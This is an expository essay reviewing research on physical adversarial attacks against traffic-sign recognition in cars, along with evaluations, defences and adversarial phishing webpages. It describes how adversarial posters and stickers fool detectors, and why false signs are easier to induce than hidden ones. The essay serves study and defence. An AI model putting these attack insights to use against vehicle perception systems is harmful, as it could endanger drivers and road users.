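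All three were white-box attacks on standard networks. They show that an unhardened classifier can fail under changes far outside any Lp budget, even when the input comes from a camera. None of the experiments included a hardened version of the same network, so they can't show how much hardening would have helped.

### From a cropped sign to a whole car

A sign classifier receives a picture that already contains one sign, but a car needs a detector, which has to find signs in a whole scene and then label them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that physical attacks on sign classifiers did not yet fool standard detectors. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which moved the attack from the object to a dotted sticker on the camera, the dispute began when one group argued in 2017 that physical attacks would not easily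 survive realistic conditions. The teams of Athalye and Eykholt then produced attacks that did, and the objection about detectors followed. Eykholt's team soon extended its method to a detector.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs fooled the car consistently in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the model. This showed that such an attack was possible, but one success is little evidence of how often published attacks work on other cars.

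A broader test found a much lower success rate. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, tried published attacks on four commercial cars. Of 30 combinations of attack and car function, 28 failed, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. Since two out of 30 is also 6.67%, the other two combinations must have worked on every run.

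The paper attributes part of the gap to memory. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign at some location, it tends to keep displaying that sign even if later video frames do not show it clearly. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed in nearly every frame. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of hiding it in 20 frames in a row is about 12%. An attacker who wants a false sign to appear has an easier task. Under the same assumption, an attack that causes a false reading in only 10% of frames has about an 88% chance of causing at least one in 20 frames. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones look alike, but the asymmetry remains.

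Eykholt's team expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. Their altered stop sign got the wrong label in 84.8% of frames, so that label would win almost every vote. But a car that remembers signs could display the stop sign after only a few correct readings.

### False signs on commercial displays

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the easier goal of making a detector report a sign where there is none. The researchers used a text-to-image model to design posters that a detector would mistake for a sign but most people would not. There is no original image to measure the posters' distance from, so no perturbation budget applies.

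On two commercial cars, the false signs appeared on the display in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The researchers moved the car away after each run to clear its memory of the site. In frame-by-frame tests on a research detector, false stop signs worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. In a car that remembers detected signs, even the night-time rate could be enough to make the sign appear on nearly every approach.

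Memory makes a false sign easier to produce, so it can't explain why some earlier attacks that tried to produce one did poorly. A more likely reason is that they transferred poorly to unfamiliar models. In digital tests with eight detectors, an older attack that optimised individual pixels succeeded in 98.6% of cases on its source model, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on the other seven. The new posters had an average success rate of 82.7% across all eight.

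The posters may transfer better because they rely on features that many detectors share. When the researchers removed the word "STOP" from the design, people saw a stop sign in only 19% of the images, but the detector found one in 82%. Removing the shape or the colour affected the detector more. This fits the shared-features explanation, but the researchers say they do not understand why their attack transfers so well.

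In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the posters for real signs, while 90% took genuine signs for real. Since about a fifth of respondents also misread the posters, a classifier's mistake on them is a less clear-cut error than classifying a turtle as a rifle.

The commercial tests recorded only what the display showed, so the researchers used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign could make a car stop. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with their poster and in none with three older designs. The poster succeeded because it worked from 30 metres away. One older design worked only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

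### Errors in simulation and in the driving system

An attack can cause many wrong detections without changing how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites patches on the road surface that caused a car with a lane-centring system to leave its lane before a driver could react. The effect of an error therefore depends on which part of the system receives it and how long it lasts.

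Results in a simulator can differ from results on physical objects. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage designed in a driving simulator by wrapping it around a 1:18 scale model car. The camouflage fooled three groups of networks in 66% to 73% of physical tests, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that simulators can also mislead defenders in the opposite direction, because a simulator with easier conditions than the real world can hide failures that would occur on the road.

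Physical tests avoid these errors, but researchers can run far fewer of them. The study of four cars ran each combination only three times. An attack that worked on half of all drives would still fail all three one time in eight, so one failed combination is weak evidence about that attack. Twenty-eight failed combinations together are much stronger evidence that published success rates do not hold for commercial cars.

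### Whether the commercial models were hardened

Neither study named its cars or had access to their models, so nobody outside the manufacturers can tell whether the networks had adversarial training. The 28 failures could be due to a hardened detector, but memory, a different camera or an unfamiliar network design could also explain them. The successful posters do not prove that the models lacked hardening either, because networks hardened against small pixel changes still fail against many attacks they were not trained on.

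The poster study tested several defences on its research detector, but not adversarial training. JPEG compression, blurring and noise only partly reduced the attack's success. One method for finding suspicious patches lowered the attack's success rate to 44%, but also lowered the detection rate for genuine signs to 4%, which would make the system useless.

These tests expose a model to several kinds of change at once. As a car approaches a poster, the poster grows, tilts and changes in brightness in the camera's image, in addition to the changes the attacker designed. Tramèr and Boneh found that even a network trained against both L∞ changes and rotations lost accuracy when an attacker combined the two. Robust accuracy measured under one norm does not cover such combinations.

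### What real attackers have done

Almost all the attacks described so far come from researchers. Guo and colleagues list fraud detection, medical imaging and content moderation among the systems at risk, but we can't learn from that list how criminals choose their methods.

Phishing pages offer some direct evidence. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses 100 pages that real attackers built and that got past a security company's machine-learning detector. Two examples show a blurred logo and an odd background pattern. Anyone with an image editor could make such changes without a gradient or a copy of the model. Both changes are plainly visible, as Brown's team had expected of attackers who care only about the result.

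Investigators partly have to guess at the attackers' methods. They can see that a logo is blurred, but not whether the blur caused the detector's mistake or whether the attacker intended it to. The researchers note that being certain would require asking the person who made the page. The sample also contains only pages that evaded one company's detector, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such edits fail or how common computed attacks are elsewhere. Still, a deployed detector can miss pages with crude visual changes, which a test limited to faint Lp perturbations would not include.
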